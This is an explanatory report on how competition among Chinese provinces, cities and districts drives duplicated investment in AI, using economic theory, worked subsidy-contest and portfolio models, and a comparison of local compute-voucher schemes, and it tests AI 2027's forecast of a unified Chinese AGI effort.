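# Local government competition and duplicated investment in China's AI industrial policy

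## Who makes AI policy in China, and what forecasts of a unified effort assume

Chinese provinces, cities and districts compete to attract artificial intelligence (AI) companies. They offer subsidised computing, cash rewards, space in dedicated parks and investment from government funds, and many of them pay for much the same things. The central government in Beijing encourages these efforts but complains about the duplication. The competition also matters to people who forecast AI's development, because some of them expect China to make a unified effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Such an effort would pool the country's leading AI researchers, computing and money in a single state-directed project. Those resources are currently spread across many governments and firms.

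### Who controls what

China is a unitary state, so in law every local government answers to the central government. Below the centre are 31 provincial-level units on the mainland, more than 300 cities and prefectures, and roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts. The word "locality" covers all of these. Each level has a Communist Party committee alongside the government, and the committee's secretary outranks the governor or mayor. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* recounts that when central instructions on AI came down in 2025, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called special meetings to carry them out, and Zhejiang's party secretary promised a new computing system.

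In Beijing, the State Council (the cabinet) issues national AI plans. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates the current push to spread AI through the economy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) writes programmes for manufacturers and technology companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, reviews generative AI services before they open to the public.

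"Beijing" is shorthand for these competing agencies, and the balance of power among them has shifted. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the Ministry of Science and Technology led after 2017, the internet regulator (the CAC) dominated from 2020 to 2022 while the Party was disciplining China's technology companies, and the NDRC gained ground after ChatGPT appeared and growth slowed. The NDRC signed the 2023 generative AI regulation second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Chinese officials take this order seriously because it affects budgets and careers.

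Local governments control most of the support a company can receive. They sell the right to use public land, run the industrial parks, pay most of the subsidies out of their own budgets and set up their own investment funds. Their officials have career and tax reasons to be generous. Local support also adds to central support. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on China's newest Five-Year Plan, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20% advantage when government buyers compare bids, with provincial and municipal incentives on top.

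Local governments have less to spend than they used to. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (September 2025), points to the collapse of income from land sales, which had financed local governments through the long housing boom, and to tax revenue that has barely grown since 2021. A chart he reproduces from the research firm Rhodium Group shows fiscal revenue falling from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Some localities have stopped paying staff and contractors on time. But the shortage is uneven, and the places with the most AI companies (Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and the rest of Guangdong) are among the better off.

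### How a national plan becomes local policy

China's modern AI policy starts in July 2017, when the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become the primary global centre of AI innovation by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

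The plan's principles cite the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings, which could suggest a unified AGI effort, but the next principle leaves the choice of technical route to companies. A later section encourages localities to build AI clusters based on their own strengths, with national AI parks and local pilot schemes whose lessons other places can copy. The State Council made a new office in the science ministry responsible for carrying out the plan.

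By December 2017, local governments were already rushing out their own versions without waiting for detailed orders, China Daily (2017) reported. That November, according to the same report, the central government had assigned national AI platforms to four companies: Alibaba for smart cities, Baidu for self-driving cars, Tencent for medicine and iFlytek for speech. Beijing picked champions, but it divided the field among them and left the companies separate. In December, MIIT also published a three-year action plan with nearer-term and more measurable goals, available in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

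Sheehan calls this way of governing "call-and-response". Through a national plan of this type, the leadership signals to every official, investor and university president that it cares about a technology and will reward people who act on it. The plan does not appropriate money or assign duties as an American statute would. The responses he collected in 2018 varied widely. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software that tracks people through security cameras. A university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in. The Carnegie Endowment describes the overall result as provinces and cities competing to become national AI hubs.

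In August 2025 the State Council issued a second call, its "AI Plus" plan, to every provincial government and ministry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The plan covers six fields, from science to public administration, and sets a penetration rate for new smart devices and AI agents of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but it does not define penetration. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats the percentages as signals to officials and firms about where to put their effort, and looks to ministries and provinces for the detail. The plan assigns responsibilities in one short paragraph at the end, which says that the NDRC coordinates and all regions adapt the work to local conditions.

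The ministries responded with plans for individual industries. The NDRC and the energy administration issued one for energy, and eight departments led by MIIT followed in January 2026 with one for manufacturing, according to China Daily's *China Sets 2027 Goal for Breakthrough in Core AI Tech* (2026).

Chongqing, a south-western city that ranks as a province, is an example from the next level of government down. On 31 July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government sent its AI plan for 2026–2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), to all the city's districts and counties. The plan repeats the national 90% target, adds a local target of a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030, and commits the city to competing to become a leading centre of AI innovation and application. The Chongqing Development and Reform Commission, the local counterpart of the NDRC, drafted a separate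 "AI Plus" plan, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*. Its contents list includes industrial clusters, computing supply, AI models, financing and talent, which is close to the full range of national priorities. A national plan that asks every region to adapt to local conditions can still lead to thirty similar local plans, because few cities will choose to leave out an item that might make them rich.

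The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, outranks the others as a statement of national priorities. The Party's Central Committee adopted the proposal for it in October 2025, and the government released the plan in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in the DigiChina forum, counts 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan. Two other contributors describe changes in who makes decisions. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, reads the plan's language on the "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure as a sign that Beijing is taking back control over where data centres are built, after localities built them with little regard for demand. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, finds that the plan, by contrast, gives leading companies more say over technical routes and research partners.

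### Involution and duplicative investment

Chinese commentators often call this competition *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", meaning competition in which everyone spends more and nobody gains an advantage. For example, if two cities keep raising their offers for the same laboratory, it still ends up in one of them, but at greater public expense.

Duplicative investment occurs when several localities pay for similar projects and fewer would meet the demand. It often accompanies involution, but either can occur alone. A city can copy its neighbour's data centre without a bidding war, and cities can bid against each other for a single laboratory without building a second one. A count of similar projects, the sort of sameness Xi Jinping criticised in July 2025, shows duplication only when combined with some measure of use, because ten similar data centres are all needed if customers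 fill them.

Observers disagree about how much harm this competition does. An article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and foreign policy, calls provincial competition the "third engine" of involution in Chinese AI and describes more than thirty provincial governments backing rival firms, some of them based in other provinces. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025), drawing on interviews with experts, concludes instead that competition for talent and capital among specialised regional clusters was helping Chinese AI develop, chiefly in consumer services. Much of that argument depends on the clusters being specialised, since clusters that do different things are not duplicates. Sheehan takes a position in between, arguing that many local responses to a national plan are plainly wasteful individually, but that the campaign as a whole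 can still be worthwhile if the technology has enough uses.

### What *AI 2027* has China do

The best-known forecast of a unified Chinese effort is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the original text, the Chinese storyline reaches a turning point in mid-2026, when China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) and its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American models.

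In this scenario, the General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, begins nationalising AI research. Companies start sharing information immediately, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent, pooling their algorithms, data and compute. China builds a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, in coastal Jiangsu province, with a giant data centre and secure housing where the researchers will eventually live. Almost half of China's AI compute already works for the collective, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

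The forecast's own summary is blunter. It has all new chips going to the zone, which holds 10% of the world's AI compute, about as much as one top American laboratory. The two versions are consistent only if they describe different times. Half of China's 12% share would be 6% of the world total, and the zone would approach 10% once it held four-fifths of China's compute. Neither version includes provinces, mayors or local budgets.

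Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe the scenario as a best guess and stress how uncertain they are, but they consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. They say this is because they could extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. Those trends are little help in predicting whether a Chinese leader will nationalise an industry, so the extra confidence should not apply to that prediction.

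They have since revised their dates several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They graded only the predictions for 2025, so the nationalisation was not included. At that pace it would happen in early 2027 instead of mid-2026, but they do not make this adjustment, and a political decision may not necessarily be delayed by the same factor as benchmark progress. A chart by FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, shows the AI 2027 team's expected dates for expert-level AI coders moving later during 2025, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's moving earlier again in early 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly once more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

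The Chinese storyline seems not to have been revised. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but presents it as a recommendation, not a new prediction. No post title on the AI Futures Project blog from December 2025 to early October 2026 announces a change to what China does. The announced revisions are about timing, though a post on another subject could contain a change to the Chinese storyline.

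### Four claims that evidence can test

A forecast of this kind bundles together several things that could be true or false separately:

1. Beijing has chosen AGI as the goal.
2. Beijing can redirect local money.
3. Beijing can gather the computing that matters.
4. Beijing can gather the people and firms that matter.

The evidence on the goal comes mostly from texts that analysts read differently. Sheehan notes that the AI Plus plan does not cite AGI as the driver of the changes it promises, but allows that the public emphasis on applications could be a smokescreen. Chan (2026), in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, likewise described China as pursuing a different approach to AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the opposing view, pointing to local AGI pilots from 2020 onwards and arguing that the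 spread of applications and frontier research support each other. Part of the dispute is about translation. The Five-Year Plan encourages the exploration of paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, argues that the phrase means "general-purpose" AI, a tool with many uses, and lacks the American emphasis on human-like intelligence, while the Jamestown Foundation translates it as AGI. A local "AGI" programme may therefore be anything from an attempt to build human-level AI to a subsidy for chatbots.

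It is harder for Beijing to redirect local spending than to stop it. Beijing might be able to forbid a city to build a data centre but unable to make that city pay for one in another province. Useful evidence would show what localities did with their budgets after an order from Beijing, including whether they redirected money or only relabelled existing spending.

For computing, the words "that matters" limit what counts as a contradiction. The scenario requires centralizing about half of China's existing AI compute and four-fifths of its new chips, so localities could keep the rest without contradicting it. Beijing might manage this without changing local budgets, by directing where chips go when they leave the factory. The relevant evidence is where the advanced chips are, who owns them and whether they can work together on one training run.

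China's AI researchers mostly work for competing companies. The War on the Rocks article describes firms including ByteDance and Tencent offering millions to recruit one another's staff. Evidence that Beijing can bring these researchers together would include mergers that companies did not seek, researchers moving to state laboratories on government orders, or rivals sharing their training methods.

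## Why local governments invest in the same things: theory and a worked model

Economists and political scientists, mostly trying to explain China's growth, have argued since the 1990s about why its localities invest so eagerly. Some think officials want promotion, and others think they want tax revenue. Still others point to an administrative structure in which nobody is well placed to stop a city from copying its neighbour. If mayors build AI parks to get promoted, Beijing can change how it judges them, but if they build them for the revenue, it has to change the tax system.

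### Promotion tournaments

The Communist Party appoints local leaders from above. According to the tournament theory, it compares officials who run similar places and promotes the ones whose economies grow fastest, however well or badly the group does overall. Li and Zhou tested this in *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005), using data on the top leaders of China's provinces between 1979 and 1995. They found that better economic performance raised a leader's chance of promotion and lowered the chance of removal, and that the average over a whole term mattered more than any single year. In *中国地方官员的晋升锦标赛模式研究* (2007), Zhou later called the tournament an important source of China's economic miracle, but said its incentives conflict with the proper functions of government.

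A mayor competing for promotion has a good reason to copy other cities. Suppose the neighbouring city opens an AI park. If such parks work, a mayor without one falls behind, and if they all fail, a mayor who built one is no worse off than the rest. But ambition alone does not guarantee duplication. A mayor who is already far behind might gamble on something different. Xu, Li and Wang, in *区域一体化、经济增长与政治晋升*, modelled a related choice and showed that the same wish for promotion can lead officials either to close their local markets or to integrate them with a neighbour's, depending on the conditions.

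Later tests have mostly gone against the theory, at least for senior officials. Su and Tao report in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024) that in 2010 Tao and other colleagues could not reproduce Li and Zhou's result after correcting errors in the data. Su and Tao's own data cover provincial party secretaries and governors from 1978 to 2020, about one in ten of whom won promotion in a given year. Growth made no measurable difference to their chance of promotion. The estimate is near zero, but given its margin of error in their simplest model, beating the national growth rate by one standard deviation (a typical province's distance from the average) could still have raised the chance by up to about 1.5 percentage points. Having once worked with the country's top leader raised it by about 7 percentage points, or about 17 when they compared the same official under different top leaders.

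*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) likewise found no evidence that the Party rewarded growth with higher rank at any of its congresses after the reforms began. Factional ties, education and provincial revenue collection mattered instead.

Pang, Keng and Zhang, in *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?* (2023), tested whether competition for promotion makes officials try harder, measuring effort by what cities spent and borrowed between 2000 and 2015. Neither the number of posts on offer nor an official's own odds of promotion had a significant effect. This seriously weakens the claim that promotion tournaments drive local investment, but it is less of a problem for the claim that they drive copying, because officials could all be trying equally hard at the same thing.

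The promotion theory has more support at lower levels of government. Of the ten earlier tests that Pang and colleagues list, three support it, five do not, and two support it only for county leaders. Most urban districts have county rank, so the theory may explain a district's AI subsidies better than a province's AI plan.

### Taxes collected where firms produce

Weingast, Qian and Montinola report in *Federalism, Chinese Style* (1994) that township officials in Guangdong did not want to move up to the county, and provincial officials did not want to move up to Beijing, because lower posts gave them more freedom and more money. The paper's own explanation of local behaviour starts from revenue.

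According to the theory of market-preserving federalism, competition between governments is good for an economy under certain conditions. There must be several levels of government, each with its own area of authority, and the national government must be unable to take that authority back at will. Local governments must have the main responsibility for their economies, within a common market where goods, workers and capital move freely. They must also face hard budget constraints, meaning nobody rescues a government that overspends. Under these conditions, a city that treats companies badly loses them and their taxes to cities that treat them better.

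China met some of these conditions in the 1980s. Each province agreed with Beijing on how much revenue to hand over and kept the rest. Of the 35 provinces and cities with such agreements between 1988 and 1993, 19 kept every additional yuan of local revenue they raised.

A tax reform in 1994 ended those contracts. Tao Ran and Yang Dali (2008), in *财政收入需要与地方政府在中国转轨和增长中的作用*, argue that the reform also changed what local governments wanted from business. Under the contracts, local governments had founded and owned factories to raise revenue. After the reform, they gradually shifted from owning companies to taxing them, and they wanted taxable companies regardless of who owned them.

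The main tax is value-added tax (VAT), which companies pay on the difference between what they sell and what they buy. Suppose a factory adds 100 million yuan of value in a year and sells everything to other provinces. At the standard 13% rate, it owes 13 million yuan. Under the split Beijing set in 2016, half of that (6.5 million yuan) goes to the province and city where the factory pays its taxes. The places where the customers live get none of this local share. If a city lets its neighbour have the factory, its own residents' purchases therefore help fund the neighbour's budget.

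A data centre gives a city less reason to invest. The VAT rate on computing services is 6%, so the same 100 million yuan of added value would bring the locality 3 million. The locality may receive nothing in the early years, because the operator can deduct the VAT it paid on its servers. A data centre also employs few people once it is running. A city may still want one because construction counts immediately as local investment, and the mayor may hope it will attract AI companies.

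One objection to the revenue theory is that officials may have no personal reason to care how much their city collects, since the money is not theirs. But the city's payroll depends on that revenue, which gives them some reason to care. Promotion may be another reason. Shih and colleagues found that collecting revenue helped officials get promoted, but Su and Tao, summarising the same study, report no effect for revenue growth, so the link between taxes and careers is uncertain.

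If all the conditions of the theory held, much of the duplication should fade. Weingast and colleagues expected localities to try different policies and copy the ones that worked, but not to end up alike, because industries have different needs and would settle in the places that suited them. But China had no proper common market. In the 1980s, for example, a prefecture in southern Hunan put tax offices on its border with Guangdong to stop goods leaving for the higher prices there. (It removed them after 1988 and collected far more revenue from the trade that followed.) Barriers like these can keep a small local factory in business even when there is a better one elsewhere. China ended up with more than 100 assembly lines for colour televisions, at least one in every province, and the number of car makers rose from 58 to 116 by 1987. The first 58 existed before the reforms, though, so the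 new tax incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

### Soft budgets

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" for socialist firms that could keep losing money because the state always covered their losses. Similarly, if city officials expect a state bank or a higher government to pay for a failed project, they have less reason to check whether it will have customers. Weingast and colleagues warned that localities with influence over credit would borrow too much to finance too many investments. They also report that in 1989 about three million small township and village enterprises, which faced hard budgets, went bankrupt or passed to new owners, while the state rescued almost every loss-making state-owned enterprise.

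Zhou Xueguang's *逆向软预算约束* describes a reverse soft budget constraint, in which grassroots governments overshoot their budgets and then demand the missing money from the organisations and residents below them. Zhou argues that superiors cannot see everything their subordinates do, so career-minded officials favour large, resource-intensive projects. The superiors have an interest in the same successes and do little to stop the overspending.

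*China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) finds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since local budgets tightened. The state now relies more on mandates and investment funds, which spread the cost of industrial policy across firms and institutions. Zhou's account suggests that some cities short of cash will keep competing for AI companies and shift the cost to someone else, though others might drop out.

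### Many governments with one list of priorities

Beijing could, in principle, tell most cities to leave AI to the others, but Kenneth Lieberthal, an American political scientist, explained in 1992 why such coordination is difficult. In his model, "fragmented authoritarianism", ministries and territorial governments share authority below the top leadership, and many cannot give one another orders. A province, for example, has the same rank as a ministry. They make policy by bargaining, each pursuing its own interests.

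Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, applies the model to the 2017 AI plan, which put little weight on coordination. Local officials took this as permission to compete within the "bounds of the permissible", meaning they could pursue their own interests if they respected Beijing's red lines. Under this arrangement, no one has to decide which projects go to Hefei and which to Nanjing. However, Bartley argues that central control has grown since 2022.

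Lin Yifu and Liu Peilin (2004), in *地方保护和市场分割*, put more of the blame on Beijing. They traced local protectionism largely to the national strategy of catching up with richer countries through heavy industry, which continued after local governments gained more power. If they are right, the duplication begins with Beijing's choice of favoured industries, which now include AI. Stricter supervision of mayors would not change that choice.

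The central government also spreads policies by moving leaders from one province to another. Lu compared provincial governments' work reports and found that two reports from the same leader differed less in how often they used a given phrase, by about 22.5% of a standard deviation. The composition of provincial spending also became more similar. This kind of duplication can arise without competition, when a governor repeats in a new post what seemed to work in the old one.

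### A subsidy contest

A small model called a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, shows how quickly cities can use up the value of what they are competing for. The numbers in it are illustrative, not estimates of what Chinese cities spend.

Suppose that n identical cities compete for one AI company, which is worth V to the city that gets it. Each city spends money before the company chooses, for example on preparing land and putting up a building, and cannot get the money back. A city's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If it spends x and the other cities together spend S, its expected gain is

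V · x/(x + S) − x.

Each extra yuan raises the chance of winning, but by less than the yuan before it. The city should stop when one more yuan brings in exactly one yuan of expected value, which happens when

V · S/(x + S)² = 1.

Because the cities are identical, they all spend the same amount, so S = (n − 1)x. Substituting this into the equation gives spending of x = V(n − 1)/n² per city and V(n − 1)/n in total. If the company is worth 100 million yuan, the results are as follows.

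| Competing cities | Each city spends (million yuan) | All cities spend (million yuan) | Value left over (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 96.7 | 3.3 |

With ten cities, the winner makes a net gain of 91 million yuan and the other nine lose 9 million each. Each mayor's decision is still reasonable, because a city that expected each of the others to spend 9 million would also choose to spend 9 million.

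The two-city case shows involution in its simplest form and why it is hard to stop. If both cities agreed to spend only 1 million yuan, each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected gain would be 49 million instead of 25 million. But a city that trusted its rival to keep the agreement would do best to break it and spend 9 million, for a 90% chance of winning and an expected gain of 81 million. The rival would then raise its own spending, and both cities would end up spending 25 million again.

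Soft budgets make the contest more expensive. If a bank or a higher level of government ends up covering half of each city's spending, cities act as if spending were half price and spend twice as much. Ten cities then spend a combined 180 million yuan on a company worth 100 million.

How much of this spending is waste depends on what the cities spend it on. The model fits roads and buildings, which the losing cities have to pay for too. It does not fit a cash reward or refund that a city pays only to a company that moves in, because the losing cities keep their money. Ten evenly matched cities might still bid the reward up to nearly 100 million yuan, but the money would go from taxpayers to the company, which might spend it on research.

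A company's value to a city also differs from its value to China. If the company would have done equally well in any of the ten cities, the country gains nothing from the contest, and the whole 90 million yuan only determines where the company locates. If the company would not exist without the support, the country gains a company that may be worth much more than V.

### The value of several attempts

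The contest has only one prize. Research is different because nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so the losing attempts may have been worth making.

Suppose that ten cities each back a different solution to a problem, and each solution has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. If all ten cities back the same solution, they succeed or fail together and the chance is only 10%. If they split between two solutions, it is 19%. These figures are also only illustrative, but they show that adding cities raises the chance of success only if they try different solutions.

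Both extreme cases produce one success on average. Ten different ideas usually produce zero, one or two successes, while ten copies all succeed one time in ten and otherwise all fail. When all ten copies succeed, one might have been enough.

Each further attempt also adds less than the one before. The first raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and the tenth by just under 4. If a solution is worth 1 billion yuan to the country, the tenth attempt is worth about 39 million yuan, so it makes sense only if it costs less than that.

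Weingast and colleagues describe a real comparison of this kind. In 1989 Heilongjiang, a conservative province, spent money to slow price increases for 383 goods in the official inflation index. Guangdong had freed the prices of the same goods, and they had fallen at no cost to the government. Heilongjiang appears to have abandoned its policy. If Beijing had imposed either policy on both provinces, it would have been harder to see which one worked.

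### Projects that need a minimum size

All of this assumes that each city has enough resources for a serious attempt. Suppose a project needs 100 units of money or compute, and the country has 300. If ten cities get 30 units each, none of them can carry out the project and all 300 units are wasted. If three cities get 100 units each, all three can attempt it.

The table below combines the two calculations. It keeps the 300 units and the 10% chance for each attempt, and assumes that the attempts use different ideas.

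| Units that one attempt needs | Attempts the country can fund | Chance of success with the best division | Chance if ten cities get equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 60 | 5 | 41% | 0% |
| 100 | 3 | 27% | 0% |
| 300 | 1 | 10% | 0% |

An equal split among ten cities is the best arrangement when attempts are cheap, but useless when they are expensive. Even then, putting everything into one project is not automatically better than funding several. If an attempt needs 100 units, a single project with all 300 beats three separate ones only if its chance of success is above 27%, which it might be if success depends heavily on size. Anyone arguing for merging a country's AI laboratories therefore has to claim a similar benefit from size or show that the laboratories are all trying the same thing.

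Computing that is owned separately can also be used together. If one company can rent the computing of all ten cities and run it as a single system, it can carry out a project that no city could carry out alone.

### Which AI activities fit which calculation

Minimum size matters most clearly in training the most advanced AI models. A developer needs many advanced chips working together on one training run, so ten small clusters in ten cities may not be able to replace one large one. Local competition could do real damage if it scattered the best chips across cities.

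The search for uses of AI is closer to the ten independent attempts. A hospital in one city can try out a diagnostic tool while a port in another tries to schedule its cranes. Each attempt is fairly cheap, and a failure at the hospital is weak evidence about whether the port will succeed. But this independence is easy to lose. If ten city governments each pay for a public-service chatbot built on the same freely available model, they come much closer to repeating a single experiment.

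Research on new training methods has features of both. A small team can test an idea with modest computing power, so many groups can work at once, but somebody eventually has to test whether the idea still works at a large scale. A sensible system would fund many groups at first and concentrate its money later. Local governments are better suited to the early stage, provided they are willing to stop funding their own projects when those do badly.

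Running finished models for users is different again, because operators can divide the work among many sites. A small data centre can therefore be useful, but it can also stand half empty while developers elsewhere are short of the advanced chips they need. Yang Peihong's *重复建设的政治经济学分析* uses a model of government investment in general, in which officials may know more than their superiors, and concludes that duplication can occur even when total investment is too low. A shortage of compute in China would not, then, prove that its cities had avoided duplication.

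The subsidy contest fits best when cities compete for an existing laboratory or research team. The winning city gains the team's taxes and some prestige, while the researchers lose some working time to the move.

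## Compute, model and data vouchers: what the policy documents offer

Chinese cities use vouchers to pay part of what companies spend on AI. A compute voucher covers part of the cost of renting processors in a data centre. A model voucher covers part of the fees a company pays to use another company's AI model, and a data voucher covers part of the cost of the text, images and other material it buys to train its own. Cities and districts publish the rules in guides for applicants, so anyone can compare what they offer, but it is much harder to find out what they have paid.

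### How a company uses a voucher

Shenzhen's scheme is the closest to an ordinary voucher. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025) opens the scheme to companies, universities and research institutes in the city that spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on computing to train large AI models and check the results. Applicants sign a contract with a supplier on the city's approved list and send it to the bureau with an audit report, a tax certificate and proof that the project's leader and two other main members work full time in Shenzhen. The bureau normally decides within 60 working days. Vouchers cover up to half the contract's value, or 60% for companies less than a year old, with a limit of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) a year for each applicant.

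The customer gets its discount when it pays the bill, because the supplier accepts the voucher as part of the payment and collects that money from the city after finishing the work. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) requires the supplier to submit invoices, bank records and evidence of what the customer trained. In that round, which opened in March 2026, suppliers could claim for work they had finished as early as July 2024.

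Beijing E-Town, an industrial zone in the south-east of the capital with its own AI policy, pays its computing vouchers as refunds. A company that rented computing there between January and June 2026 could apply only from 31 August, according to the zone's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). Officials then check the papers, experts review the project, outside auditors examine the accounts, and the zone publishes the names of successful applicants before it pays. For a start-up short of cash, a refund that arrives more than seven months after a January bill is worth much less than a discount.

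Much of this paperwork guards against fraud. A company could otherwise rent processors from a friendly supplier at an inflated price and share the refund. Shenzhen, Shanghai, E-Town and the city of Beijing all exclude suppliers with ties to the customer, and all but Shenzhen also refuse to pay for storage and networking. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) includes a form on which applicants list every training job, with the type of chip and the start and end times to the second. Inspectors can check any entry against the computer's logs. The form's worked example is a company that rents 128 chips for 90 days and keeps them busy 88% of the time.

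Applicants also have to be local. E-Town's companies must operate within its 225 square kilometres, and Shanghai asks whether an applicant's core researchers pay tax in the city. The revenue theory would predict these conditions. Some cities also influence where companies buy computing. A 2025 draft would require companies in Zhuhai, a city near Macau, to buy through the city's own platform, and Hangzhou accepts only data centres in its municipal plan and partners in its matching scheme. Vouchers can therefore bring customers to local data centres that would otherwise stand idle.

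### How vouchers spread

Chengdu, in the south-west, was the pilot region and began issuing compute vouchers in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported that the NDRC and four other authorities issued a plan that December for the programme that builds data centres in western China to serve the east. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* traces official support for vouchers to the NDRC's guidance for this programme. The central government seems to have taken up an idea that Chengdu was already trying, and other cities then had its approval to copy it.

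The first vouchers were worth $140,000 to $280,000 per company, according to an early press report summarised in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*. In 2024 the city of Beijing refunded 20% of a computing bill up to 2 million yuan a year, according to the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券补贴政策申报说明* (2024). Shenzhen's limit that year was 3 million yuan for small and medium-sized companies and 2 million yuan for larger ones, according to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024). By 2025 Shenzhen had raised its limit to 10 million yuan and Beijing had raised its limit to 30 million yuan.

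Some of the copying is visible in the texts. In March 2025 Zhuhai published a draft, *珠海市推动人工智能与机器人产业高质量发展若干措施（征求意见稿）* (2025), with the same 50% and 60% rates as Shenzhen and the same limit of 10 million yuan a year. The main difference was that Zhuhai's draft offered the higher rate to companies that had filed an algorithm or AI service with the regulator, while Shenzhen offers it to new companies. Shanghai issued its measures, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), on 28 July 2025. A month later, the Wenzhou government's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025) described the purchases that qualify for a model voucher in almost exactly Shanghai's words. Wenzhou, a manufacturing city in Zhejiang, may have taken the wording from the provincial measures on which it based its own.

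Wenzhou's subsidy is less generous than Shanghai's, however. Its districts pay at most 500,000 yuan a year towards a company's computing, one-twentieth of Shenzhen's limit. A city can offer the same type of subsidy as other cities at little cost by setting a low limit.

Local officials do feel pressure to follow their neighbours. For *警惕算力招商内卷*, an article in Xinhua's magazine *Outlook*, Wang, Zhu and Lu (2026) interviewed officials in the Yangtze delta who knew that AI policy should suit local conditions but feared that neighbouring cities would pull ahead. One city with strong manufacturing and little need for computing introduced vouchers because its neighbours had, and some went unclaimed. The city kept the money for those vouchers, so the mistake cost it little.

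### What a 10 million yuan bill would bring back

Suppose a start-up more than a year old spends 10 million yuan renting computing power to train a model, and officials accept the whole bill and pay the highest rate. The table shows how much it would recover under each scheme. The Zhuhai terms are from the draft.

| Locality and year of terms | Budget for computing (million yuan) | Highest rate | Limit per company (million yuan) | Refund on a 10 million yuan bill (million yuan) |
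|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 2025 | 600 | 30% from the city; up to 100% for one year with district money | None stated | 3; up to 10 with district money |
| Shenzhen, 2025 | Up to 500 a year, for model development and training | 50%; 60% for companies under a year old | 10 a year | 5 |
| City of Beijing, 2026 | Not stated | 10% or 20% for companies | 0.3 to 5 | 0, 0.3 or 1 |
| Beijing E-Town, 2026 | 100 a year | 30% | 20 a year | 3 |
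| Hangzhou, 2024 | 250 a year | 30% on Chinese computing; usually 20% on other | 8 a year | 3 or 2 |
| Zhuhai, 2025 | Up to 500 in total | 50%; 60% with a filed service | 10 a year | 5 or 6 |
| Wenzhou, 2025 | Not stated | 30% on Chinese-controlled computing; 10% on other | 0.5 a year | 0.5 |

Shanghai's offer has the widest range. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), an English summary, gives a rate of up to 30%. The Chinese text adds that the city and a district together can cover the entire rent for up to one year, with priority for young and small companies. For companies in its "large-model ecosystem space", a cluster for AI developers, the 2026 application form has a blank for the space's operator to recommend a percentage. Two similar start-ups could therefore receive very different amounts.

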